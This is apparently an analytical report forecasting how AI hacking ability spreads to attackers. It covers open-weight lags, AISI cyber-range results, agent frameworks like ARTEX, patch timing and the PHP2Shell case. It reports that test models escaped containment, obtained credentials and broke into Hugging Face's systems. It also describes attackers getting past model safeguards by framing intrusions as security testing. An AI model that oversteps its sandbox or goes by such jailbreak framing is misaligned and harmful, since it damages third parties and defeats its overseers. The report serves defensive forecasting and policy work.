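The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0. Results from METR, a research organisation that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. But AISI has few tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

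A lag can be converted into a difference in ability:

factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, and the length of task that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model can do tasks about 2.4 times (2^1.28) as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model can reliably do tasks that take an expert ten hours, the open-weight model can reliably do tasks that take about four.

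| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 | 10.1 |

The lag can therefore shrink without open models getting any closer in ability. The middle of AISI's range for the 2025 lag is 8 months, which is a twofold gap in ability if ability doubles every 8 months. The middle of its 2026 range is 5.5 months, which is a 2.25-fold gap if ability doubles every 4.7 months. By these figures, the gap grew slightly. However, AISI's later estimate of the doubling time also covers 2025. If ability was already doubling every 4.7 months then, the 2025 gap was 3.25-fold and open models did get closer. The second reading is probably better because it uses more data.

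A factor of 2.4 matters only for attacks that the closed model can do and the open one can't. In the ten-hour example, both models can carry out an intrusion that takes an expert two hours.

### Zero Energy

AISI's laboratory result of 1 December 2026 gives forecasters a new date from which to measure the spread of this ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

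AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

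The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least about 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it leaves out unfinished attempts, in which the model may have been struggling.

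AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. They also don't show that every well-defended network is now vulnerable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so better evasion probably doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra solved a range that its predecessor never solved.

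The first demonstration could be dated to 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It could also be dated to 10 to 13 November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, or to 1 December, when AISI published. Both models solved the range. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to 3 September gives early January to early April 2027, while adding it to 1 December gives April to July. AISI measured the lag between release dates, so it is more consistent to add it to the September date, although the public first had evidence in December. Using December instead would move the forecast 89 days later, almost as much as the three-month gap between AISI's shortest and longest lags.

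Even the September date might be too early for this ability, since AISI found longer lags on ranges than on short tasks. And the best open-weight model in AISI's published tests up to July completed the much easier Last Ones only once in ten attempts.

### Ways around the wait

For attackers, the most direct alternative to waiting for open weights is to misuse a closed model through its normal service. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used Anthropic's Claude, so those attackers didn't have to wait at all. But they had to get past Claude's safeguards and risked Anthropic noticing.

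The protection this gives depends on the developer. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, and a determined group could use more sophisticated techniques. Still, the developer of a closed model can respond when somebody gets around its safeguards, whereas an open-weight developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

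Attackers can also buy access from someone else. If the seller's account looks legitimate, the developer may have trouble telling who is using the model. The buyer has to wait only until they find a seller, but the developer could close the account at any time.

Distillation takes longer. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers so that the new model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. It is a normal way to make cheaper models, but a rival can also use it without permission. It may work less well for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits, perhaps because a closed model that refuses to write exploits produces no examples to train on.

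An attacker who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, with no further wait. A strong model's weights are a large amount of data that its developer presumably guards well, so theft is most realistic for a state or an insider. Forecasters can't sensibly estimate a lag for theft, because it might happen before the model's release or never.

A rival company can also build something similar. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scores only three points lower on Epoch AI's index. By June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Each additional developer adds safeguards that could fail and weights that someone could steal, although a second closed model doesn't make the ability available to everyone.

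Finally, attackers can get more out of a weaker model by building a better attack framework around it. Axios also mentions that the security company Aisle claims its agent system was doing better than Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system and the claim doesn't identify the tests, so it is weak evidence about attacks as a whole. But good tools, and several models checking each other's work, could plausibly make up for a few months of model progress. AISI's measurements mostly leave this out because AISI uses a simple framework to keep results comparable.

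An attacker can use whichever of these routes becomes available first. The open-weight lag is therefore closer to an upper limit on the wait than to a best estimate, because the other routes can shorten the wait but not lengthen it.

### The hardware for the largest open models

Few people own a computer that can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Park (2026), *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. If each parameter is stored in one byte, as when CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so holding the model would take 20 of these chips, before counting the extra memory needed to run it. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to ten chips, but might make the model's output worse.

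Renting chips is much easier than buying them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 20 chips cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. A ransomware group could easily afford that, and one rented set of chips can run many attempts at once. A teenager at home would probably use a company that hosts open models and charges by the token. AISI's estimate of $46 for a range attempt with GLM-5.2 is based on this kind of pricing.

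Criminals who use a hosting company lose some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to them, because the company could keep records or close their account. A careful attacker would have to rent chips under a false name, steal computing time or choose a smaller model. For now, hardware hinders amateurs more than organised groups, and it should matter less as developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

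### Is it worth restricting one model?

A Lawfare commentary argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into improving security than into guardrails and export bans.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk should be assessed for the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, its framework and its freedom to act, so judging models in isolation understates the danger. For example, a rule that restricts models above a certain test score would miss a weaker model in a very good framework.

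Attackers may not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that an agent running privately and helping with many tasks could transform it. On this view, the important date was 16 June, when GLM-5.2 came out, rather than the date when a model matches Mythos Preview. This argument fits the earlier evidence that mass attackers care more about cheap and reliable methods than about impressive ones, but it fits less well with GLM-5.2 stalling a third of the way through The Last Ones.

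Even a temporary delay can be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can no longer exploit the ones that have been fixed, whichever model they have.

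However, Anthropic's restriction doesn't account for all 143 days, because Z.ai would have needed time to build GLM-5.3 anyway. The restriction delayed attackers only from the date when they could have misused a generally released Mythos Preview until the date when they got an adequate substitute. If Anthropic's safeguards would have stopped nearly all attackers, the restriction gained little, because a general release would have given them little. If the safeguards would have failed within a week, the restriction gained more than four months against attackers who needed more than GPT-5.5 or an open model could provide.

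Restricting a model to vetted organisations also works better against some routes than others. It leaves fewer accounts to misuse or resell and fewer answers for rivals to train on, but it doesn't stop a rival from building its own model or an attacker from improving a framework. It may also make the model an even more attractive target for thieves, because only a few defenders have it.

A delay of a few months can still be useful, even though the argument that restriction misses the whole system is right about restriction's limits. How useful it is depends on how many flaws people can fix in that time. Z.ai's two-week delay was probably too short to help much. The company's partners could test the model and report flaws during those two weeks, but Firefox users typically waited longer than that just to receive fixes that Mozilla had already written.

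## Are intrusions by AI agents already spreading?

Attackers are already using AI agents in real intrusions, and this use seems to have grown quickly in the autumn of 2026. Most of the public evidence is of agents carrying out familiar attacks faster and against more targets. There is much less evidence of attackers' agents writing exploits for new flaws.

### The first public case

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company disclosed the campaign on 13 November and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators falsely presented the work to the model as defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses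 to sorting the stolen data, and the operators stepped in only at a few decision points.

Only a small number of intrusions succeeded. The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source. The analysts saw only two new elements, the volume of the attacks and the way the framework coordinated them.

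The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The company was well placed to judge because it could see the attackers' exchanges with its model, but outsiders could not easily check the number. The share of work done by an agent is also an imperfect measure of its autonomy, since an agent that sends thousands of routine requests could score above 90% even if a person chose every target.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attackers used its hosted model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody would have been monitoring it, so there may have been earlier cases that never became public.

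### The first half of 2026

The campaign did not set off an obvious wave of imitators. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers exploited new CVEs within a month about as often as before.

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, and had tried four of those on VulnCheck's decoy machines. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, of which 126 had become published CVEs. Attackers had exploited one of those 126. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are no more likely to target AI-discovered flaws than others, and that the evidence so far shows that AI-assisted discovery is "overhyped".

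The comparison behind the first conclusion isn't quite fair. VulnCheck compares the 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws that were exploited with its ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs, 1.4%, but that ratio includes attacks on flaws that are years old. Attackers exploited only about 0.57% of the CVEs from early 2026 within a month of publication. At that rate, about six of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws would have been attacked, instead of 14. Some of the 14 probably had more than a month to be attacked, and several were in widely used software such as Windows and Linux, so the difference may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that AI-discovered flaws are safer.

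A bigger problem is that the figure counts exploited flaws that AI found, whether or not AI carried out the attacks. A criminal who writes an exploit by hand for a flaw that Claude found adds one to the 14, while an AI agent that attacks a five-year-old flaw adds nothing. KEV lists also count each vulnerability only once, so a hundred agents could attack flaws already on the list without changing the total. Intrusions by AI agents could therefore have been spreading while VulnCheck's numbers stayed flat.

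Some attackers were in fact experimenting by the summer:

- Criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit by May, although their own errors probably spoiled the campaign.
- Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes JADEPUFFER, an attacker that broke in through an AI workflow platform and went on to database extortion. Tenable was tracking it by late July.
- In late July Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one person's agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model and chose its own targets.

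The agent that Unit 42 studied began by finding 84 servers running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and identified one as vulnerable. The attack failed because that server lacked a setting the exploit needed, and the agent moved on to look for larger groups of targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes the operator as an opportunist in Zhuhai, China, with no state programme behind the work. The operator used a permissive model, an open-source framework and public exploit code, all of which other people could also get.

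### What governments reported in the autumn

British officials changed their account of the threat within three weeks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. When the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks beginning in September.

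These statements can all be true. Attackers could have switched from ordinary tools to agents without carrying out many more attacks. Investigators may also not have understood until November what they had been seeing since September. Either way, September is an approximate date, and the size of the rise is unknown.

According to Martin, the NCSC blamed attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agents attacked known weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker would already have. They were noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work.

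The NCSC named six frameworks and called ARTEX the predominant one. ARTEX is a free program for testing an organisation's defences, and it can work with many AI models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July and its first known misuse to no later than August. The alert, dated 13 November, lists victims in sectors including finance, government, healthcare and energy. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that links ARTEX to hacks in Japan.

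Four cases give some idea of what the attackers achieved. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports two of them, the FBI alert reports one, and *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports the other.

| Target | Attacker | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | Storm-0940, which Microsoft links to the Chinese state | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts; privileged access in under three hours in several attacks |
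| More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike says is based in China | Malware planted at nine |
| South Korean financial institutions | Unnamed, after money | Personal information of about 67,000 people stolen |
| European Commission | Unnamed | Personnel systems disrupted for more than ten days |

Reports can easily exaggerate the scale of an attack, as the ConnectWise case shows. The FBI's alert first described "access" to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. A later copy, in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead, which matches Microsoft's account. Vapor Panda's campaign also had far more targets than victims, since the attackers planted malware at fewer than 5% of the targets.

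The Commission detected the first signs of the attack against it on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November. It called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name a tool. Politico reported that the European Union's computer emergency team had linked the attack to ARTEX. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly. Some of the disruption came from the Commission itself, which took several services offline as a defence.

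On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI did not name the US agencies targeted or announce any arrests.

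The October date is later than the August date in the FBI's own alert about ARTEX, even though the December warning covers more tools. Neither date is a good starting point for a curve, because "since at least" marks only the earliest activity the bureau was willing to mention. CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving attack frameworks. According to The Hacker News, the agency gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

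### A count of ARTEX installations

The best numbers on spread come from the security company Intezer, which counted ARTEX control panels, or consoles, that anyone could reach over the internet. ARTEX users run the console on their own server, and every version displays the same small icon, so an internet scan can recognise it. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November.

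The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the removal and 831 before it. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must date from September and early October.

| Period in 2026 | New consoles per week |
|---|---|
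| August | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | About 150 on average |
| 8 October to 24 November | About 1,130 on average, ranging from 900 to 1,300 |

The middle figure is a rough calculation that assumes about 40 consoles had appeared by the end of August. It shows that ARTEX was spreading quickly before its removal from GitHub. Afterwards, the number of new consoles per week was much higher but fairly steady. In the Bass model, this could be the period around the peak, when adoption is fastest, but seven weeks of data cannot show whether the rate will fall.

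Not every console belongs to an attacker. Researchers and professional testers run many of them, and some of the new users in October were probably curious, since the jump coincided with a burst of publicity. Intezer also counted internet addresses, so an operator who moved to a new server was counted twice. The median console stayed online for only eight days, so this happens often enough to affect the count.

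Even so, a large number of unconnected attackers seems likely. About 4,200 consoles appeared online in the final week of the data. If every operator had changed address once that week, each console would have been counted twice, and the true number would be about 2,100. If each console belonged to a different operator and 1% of operators were attackers, there would be 21 attackers. The 1% is invented, and some operators may run several consoles, but the share of attackers would have to be very small to bring the number below ten.

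Other counts are lower. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the internet-scanning company Censys had found 1,465 servers with exposed consoles by early November, and the FBI cited more than 1,600 at about the same time. These figures cannot be combined with Intezer's to plot growth, because each company scans differently. None of the counts includes consoles behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would presumably keep one.

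### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI developers' own models also broke into other organisations' systems during testing in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had left what the company thought was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

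Woodward and Rogoyski blame the incident with OpenAI's models on a failure of containment, and reject the frequent description in news coverage of the models as having gone rogue. They point out that people had told the models to find complex routes through a computer system, reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them properly. For Woodward and Rogoyski, the lesson is to build better test environments.

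A forecast of how fast hacking ability spreads among attackers should leave out incidents in which a laboratory loses control of its own model, because the laboratory already had the ability and no new group has gained it. Counting these incidents would also make the trend depend on how often laboratories run tests and how openly they report accidents. Tenable counts seven incidents from November 2025 to August 2026, but its list mixes hostile use with escapes from containment, so the escapes would have to be removed before the list could serve as a count of attacks. A forecast of total harm should include both, because the break-in harmed Hugging Face whether or not anyone intended it.

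Test accidents can still change the date of a first demonstration. In July, the public learned that the models that reached Hugging Face had found a new flaw and got into a real company's network, more than four months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. A forecaster estimating how soon attackers will copy this ability could reasonably start counting in July.

### How investigators recognise an agent

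The strongest evidence of intrusions by AI agents comes from the attacker's side. A company that hosts a model can read what its customers asked for, as Anthropic did in 2025. Investigators sometimes get hold of an attacker's server with the agent's instructions and notes still on it. Unit 42, for example, could quote the DeepSeek model's stated reasons for giving up on Langflow. Unit 42 could not recover any instructions from the operator after the first task, but the operator may still have given some.

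Victims see only the traffic, which is harder to interpret. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to requests that have just failed, and use of newly discovered passwords as typical signs of an agent. Speed alone is weak evidence, because attackers have been using simple scripts to send thousands of requests at a time for decades. Adjusting each failed request within a second or two is stronger evidence, because a script can adjust only in ways its author anticipated.

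Some traffic contains the word "artex", which is good evidence of ARTEX, but an attacker can easily remove or fake it. Investigators will therefore most often recognise careless users of well-known tools and may miss skilled attackers altogether. The counts are probably too low overall and biased towards ARTEX.

It is harder to tell how much of an intrusion an agent carried out by itself. The Hacker News reports that people chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns documented so far, but the agent in Unit 42's case chose its own targets. An attacker may use an agent for an hour of scanning and then take over. Britain's phrase "AI-assisted attacks" covers both partly and fully autonomous attacks, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't have to mean a rise in fully autonomous ones.

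### Could the rise be a change in reporting?

Some of the apparent spread could be due to better detection and classification. Once the FBI had published a description of ARTEX, security teams could recognize it in old records. Governments had also started using a common label, "agentic offensive frameworks", so they could group incidents that they would earlier have filed under stolen passwords or website attacks.

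Publicity can also lead people to blame AI for unrelated incidents. The FBI's alert came out on the second day of a series of outages at Microsoft, US banks and other organisations, but Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had linked any of them to the tool. In the same week, attackers used a flaw in the Optimizely platform to place malicious code on websites associated with at least 178 organisations. Counting every large incident that November as the work of AI agents would exaggerate how far such intrusions had spread.

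But new labels can't explain the sharp rise in new consoles that Intezer's scan found from September, because the scan doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack or recognising AI in it. The scan doesn't show whether a console belongs to a tester or an attacker, and the new labels may explain part of the rise in incidents reported to the NCSC, but new consoles and reported incidents both rose at about the same time. The simplest explanation is that the use of agents really increased, although the evidence is too weak to estimate by how much.

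Honeypots, decoy machines that record every request they receive, could give a better number. Their owners could count the visitors who change a failed request within seconds and try again. A weekly count from the same machines, starting before July, would show how much of the increase was real. Honeypot networks already record a useful sample of attacks. VulnCheck's recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities newly exploited in the first half of 2026, but those figures don't cover the autumn.

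Firms that investigate break-ins could publish the share of their cases with evidence of an AI agent, as Mandiant does for phishing. They would have to apply the same definition to cases from before the summer and say how many cases had too little evidence to judge. Otherwise a firm that got better at recognising agents would report a rise even if attackers' use of them hadn't changed.

### Did GLM-5.3 cause it?

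Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the most capable open hacking model, at the end of August, and the NCSC saw attacks rise from September. The timing makes the release an obvious possible cause.

The details fit less well. Attackers were misusing ARTEX by August, and that misuse probably began before the weights were available. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on attacker-controlled ARTEX servers because they are capable enough, relatively cheap, and show no obvious guardrails when the user describes the work as a security test. GLM models also work with ARTEX but are less common. If the attacks needed no new weaknesses or unusual tools, attackers had little reason to wait for a model that could build difficult exploits.

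ARTEX is a better candidate, since it appeared in July and attackers adopted it within weeks. But a good framework can't be the whole explanation, because The Hacker News reported on attackers' use of an older one, HexStrike, in September 2025, and no comparable rise followed for a year. Models became better and cheaper during that year, so the most plausible cause is the combination the NCSC describes, of an easy framework and a cheap model that is good enough.

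It is less clear how much open weights contributed. ARTEX connects to outside model providers, so an attacker using a DeepSeek model may be renting it from DeepSeek or another host without ever downloading the weights. In that case the attacker benefits from low prices and weak safeguards, which a closed model could also have. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models, and some attackers appear to be stealing access to those. VulnCheck saw intruders on its decoy machines collect credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

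To show that GLM-5.3 mattered, investigators would need to know which model each attack used, week by week. If GLM-5.3's share grew after August and its users succeeded against targets where DeepSeek's users failed, the case would be fairly strong. A rise in total attacks can't show this, because ARTEX was spreading in the same weeks.

### How many groups?

Public accounts describe about nine attackers using agents. They are the espionage group of 2025, JADEPUFFER, the operator in Zhuhai, Storm-0940, Vapor Panda, and the unnamed attackers behind the PaperCut campaign, the South Korean thefts, the Commission attack and a campaign in Taiwan that Tenable describes. The true number of groups could be four or five. Microsoft and CrowdStrike name groups separately, so one group can have two names, and any of the unnamed attackers could be one of the named groups.

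Named cases fall just short of a threshold of ten unconnected groups, but the count of consoles suggests that the real number passed ten some time in the autumn. ARTEX reached that threshold about two or three months after its release, while agent-run attacks in general reached it about a year after Anthropic first detected one. The shorter interval is the better guide to how fast a free, easy tool spreads once it exists, because the longer one includes the wait for somebody to build it.

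The count is much lower for agents that write exploits nobody had before. The zero-day that criminals had developed by May might qualify, although AI only helped them develop it. The PaperCut campaign may too, depending on whether the agents' exploits were new. On the public evidence, none of the four ARTEX cases qualifies.

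## How much can defenders slow the spread?

In the autumn of 2026, attackers' agents mostly exploited weaknesses that people already knew how to fix. Defenders can reduce the number of vulnerable systems by fixing these weaknesses, even though they can't stop attackers from downloading a model or an attack framework. A method that works on few systems is unlikely to attract many new users.

### When an exploit stops paying

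Suppose 100,000 servers share a flaw, and each is worth $10 to a criminal. A group that has to spend $20,000 on an exploit needs at least 2,000 vulnerable servers to break even. If owners patch half of the remaining servers every 20 days, the number falls to 2,000 after 113 days, and from then on another group would lose money by buying the exploit. The general formula is

t = h × log₂(Nr/C),

where N is the number of servers, r is the revenue from each, C is the cost of the exploit, and h is the time owners take to patch half of the servers that are still open.

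If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, about what Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost, the group needs only 200 servers, so the exploit is worth buying for 179 days. To bring that back to 113 days, owners would have to patch half of the remaining servers every 12.6 days.

These numbers are only examples, and the formula assumes that every server gets patched eventually. The last two columns of this table assume instead that half are never patched.

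| Days after the patch | Vulnerable servers, h = 20 days | h = 5 days | h = 20 days, half never patched | h = 5 days, half never patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,100 | 66,000 | 95,100 | 83,000 |
| 30 | 35,400 | 1,600 | 67,700 | 50,800 |
| 180 | 200 | 0 | 50,100 | 50,000 |

Faster patching makes a large difference in the first month. But if half of the servers never get the patch, the exploit stays profitable indefinitely at either price.

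### Patching within three days

In Cyentia's records, the median time companies took to complete a fix was 20 days, excluding fixes they never finished. Websites may do worse. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, the programming language behind most websites. When PHP's developers released emergency patches in October 2026, only about 85,000 addresses (1.7%) were running the releases that had been the latest until then. At least 758,000 (15%) had versions so old that the developers no longer fix them. Version numbers can make systems look less safe than they are, because operating system makers often add security fixes to old versions. Even so, Cisco's Talos group estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch.

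The US government wants its own agencies to patch much faster. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 covers how to prioritise patches by risk. According to VulnCheck, it calls for fixes within as little as three days when the system is exposed to the public, attackers could automate the attack, the damage would be severe or there is evidence of exploitation. CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, not private companies.

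In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, the first evidence of attack came more than 31 days after publication for 61% of newly exploited vulnerabilities, so an organisation that patched everything within 31 days would have been ahead of the first known attack. For another 23%, the evidence came on or before the day of publication, too early for any deadline to help. Patching within three days instead of 31 could therefore beat the first known attack for at most another 15%, assuming that a patch was available on the day of publication.

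The real benefit is probably larger, because the first attack usually reaches few organisations. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks on zero-days grew enormously after disclosure, so an organisation that patches in three days can still avoid most later attackers.

Patching every flaw by the shortest deadline would be very hard. According to Martin, NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Attackers exploit only one or two percent of new CVEs, so it makes sense to keep the shortest deadline for the riskiest ones.

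### PHP2Shell

Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, were an unplanned test of how fast defenders could act. An outside audit had found signs of one of them in 2024. Nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix risked breaking other software, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled at the PHP Foundation, the small non-profit that maintains the language.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which had used AI in its research, reported both flaws to the foundation. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation spent the next ten weeks preparing a fix and sharing it in confidence with large web hosts and software distributors.

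| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 19–20 | Rumours spread online, and people share a video that Calif published by mistake |
| 21 | One distributor publishes the fix early; PHP releases emergency patches a day ahead of plan |
| 21 | Companies and governments take hundreds of websites offline |
| 23 | Botnet operators have joined the attempts |
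| 23–24 | Most of the attacks on a group of 24 firewalls take place |
| 29 | US federal agencies reach their deadline for installing the patches |

*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. Many other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

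*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out, but these did not lead to mass break-ins. Two days later, nobody had confirmed a successful break-in, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026). *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reports that attackers then broke into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. By 29 October, GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations.

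*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) gives two reasons why the expected wave of attacks didn't come. The largest hosts already had the fix, and the flaws were hard to exploit. It is difficult to say how much each reason mattered, because no comparable set of hosts went without the early fix. The second may also have protected servers only temporarily, since a better model or a shared exploit could make the flaws easier to exploit while many servers remain unpatched.

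The attacks on firewalls show what a capable group could already do. According to the security company Dream, a suspected Chinese attacker found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 and broke into 24 (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw in an exploit made for that type of firewall. Dream found evidence that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) calls the campaign AI-enabled, but it isn't clear how much of the work AI did.

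Most of those attacks came two or three days after the patch and at least five days before the federal deadline. CISA had added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities only that week. Even a short deadline can be too late if it starts when CISA lists a flaw.

Someone also tried to exploit the flaws four days before the patch. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery is plausible because several auditors had recently found them on their own. If many people run similar models on the same code, defenders can't count on a flaw staying secret for ten weeks. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw reopened the attack path in November, after the October patches had closed it.

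### What Project Glasswing has achieved

The PHP Foundation gave hosts a head start on two flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defenders-only programme for Mythos Preview, was a much larger attempt to give defenders a head start.

In May, Anthropic published a ledger for tracking disclosures and said that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. In July, VulnCheck found that the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. By then, VulnCheck had traced 126 published CVEs to the project, about one for every 183 findings.

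Anthropic presents the project as a success and says the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That figure and the 23,019 may measure different things, since a finding can be a duplicate or a false alarm. Neither figure measures how many fixes people have installed.

The criticism of the ledger is fair, because outsiders can't judge a head start without knowing what defenders did with it. The low number of CVEs is weaker evidence for VulnCheck's view that AI-assisted discovery is overhyped. Developers have to confirm a finding and write a fix before they publish the finding, which can easily take longer than the months between April and July. They may also fix some flaws without requesting a CVE.

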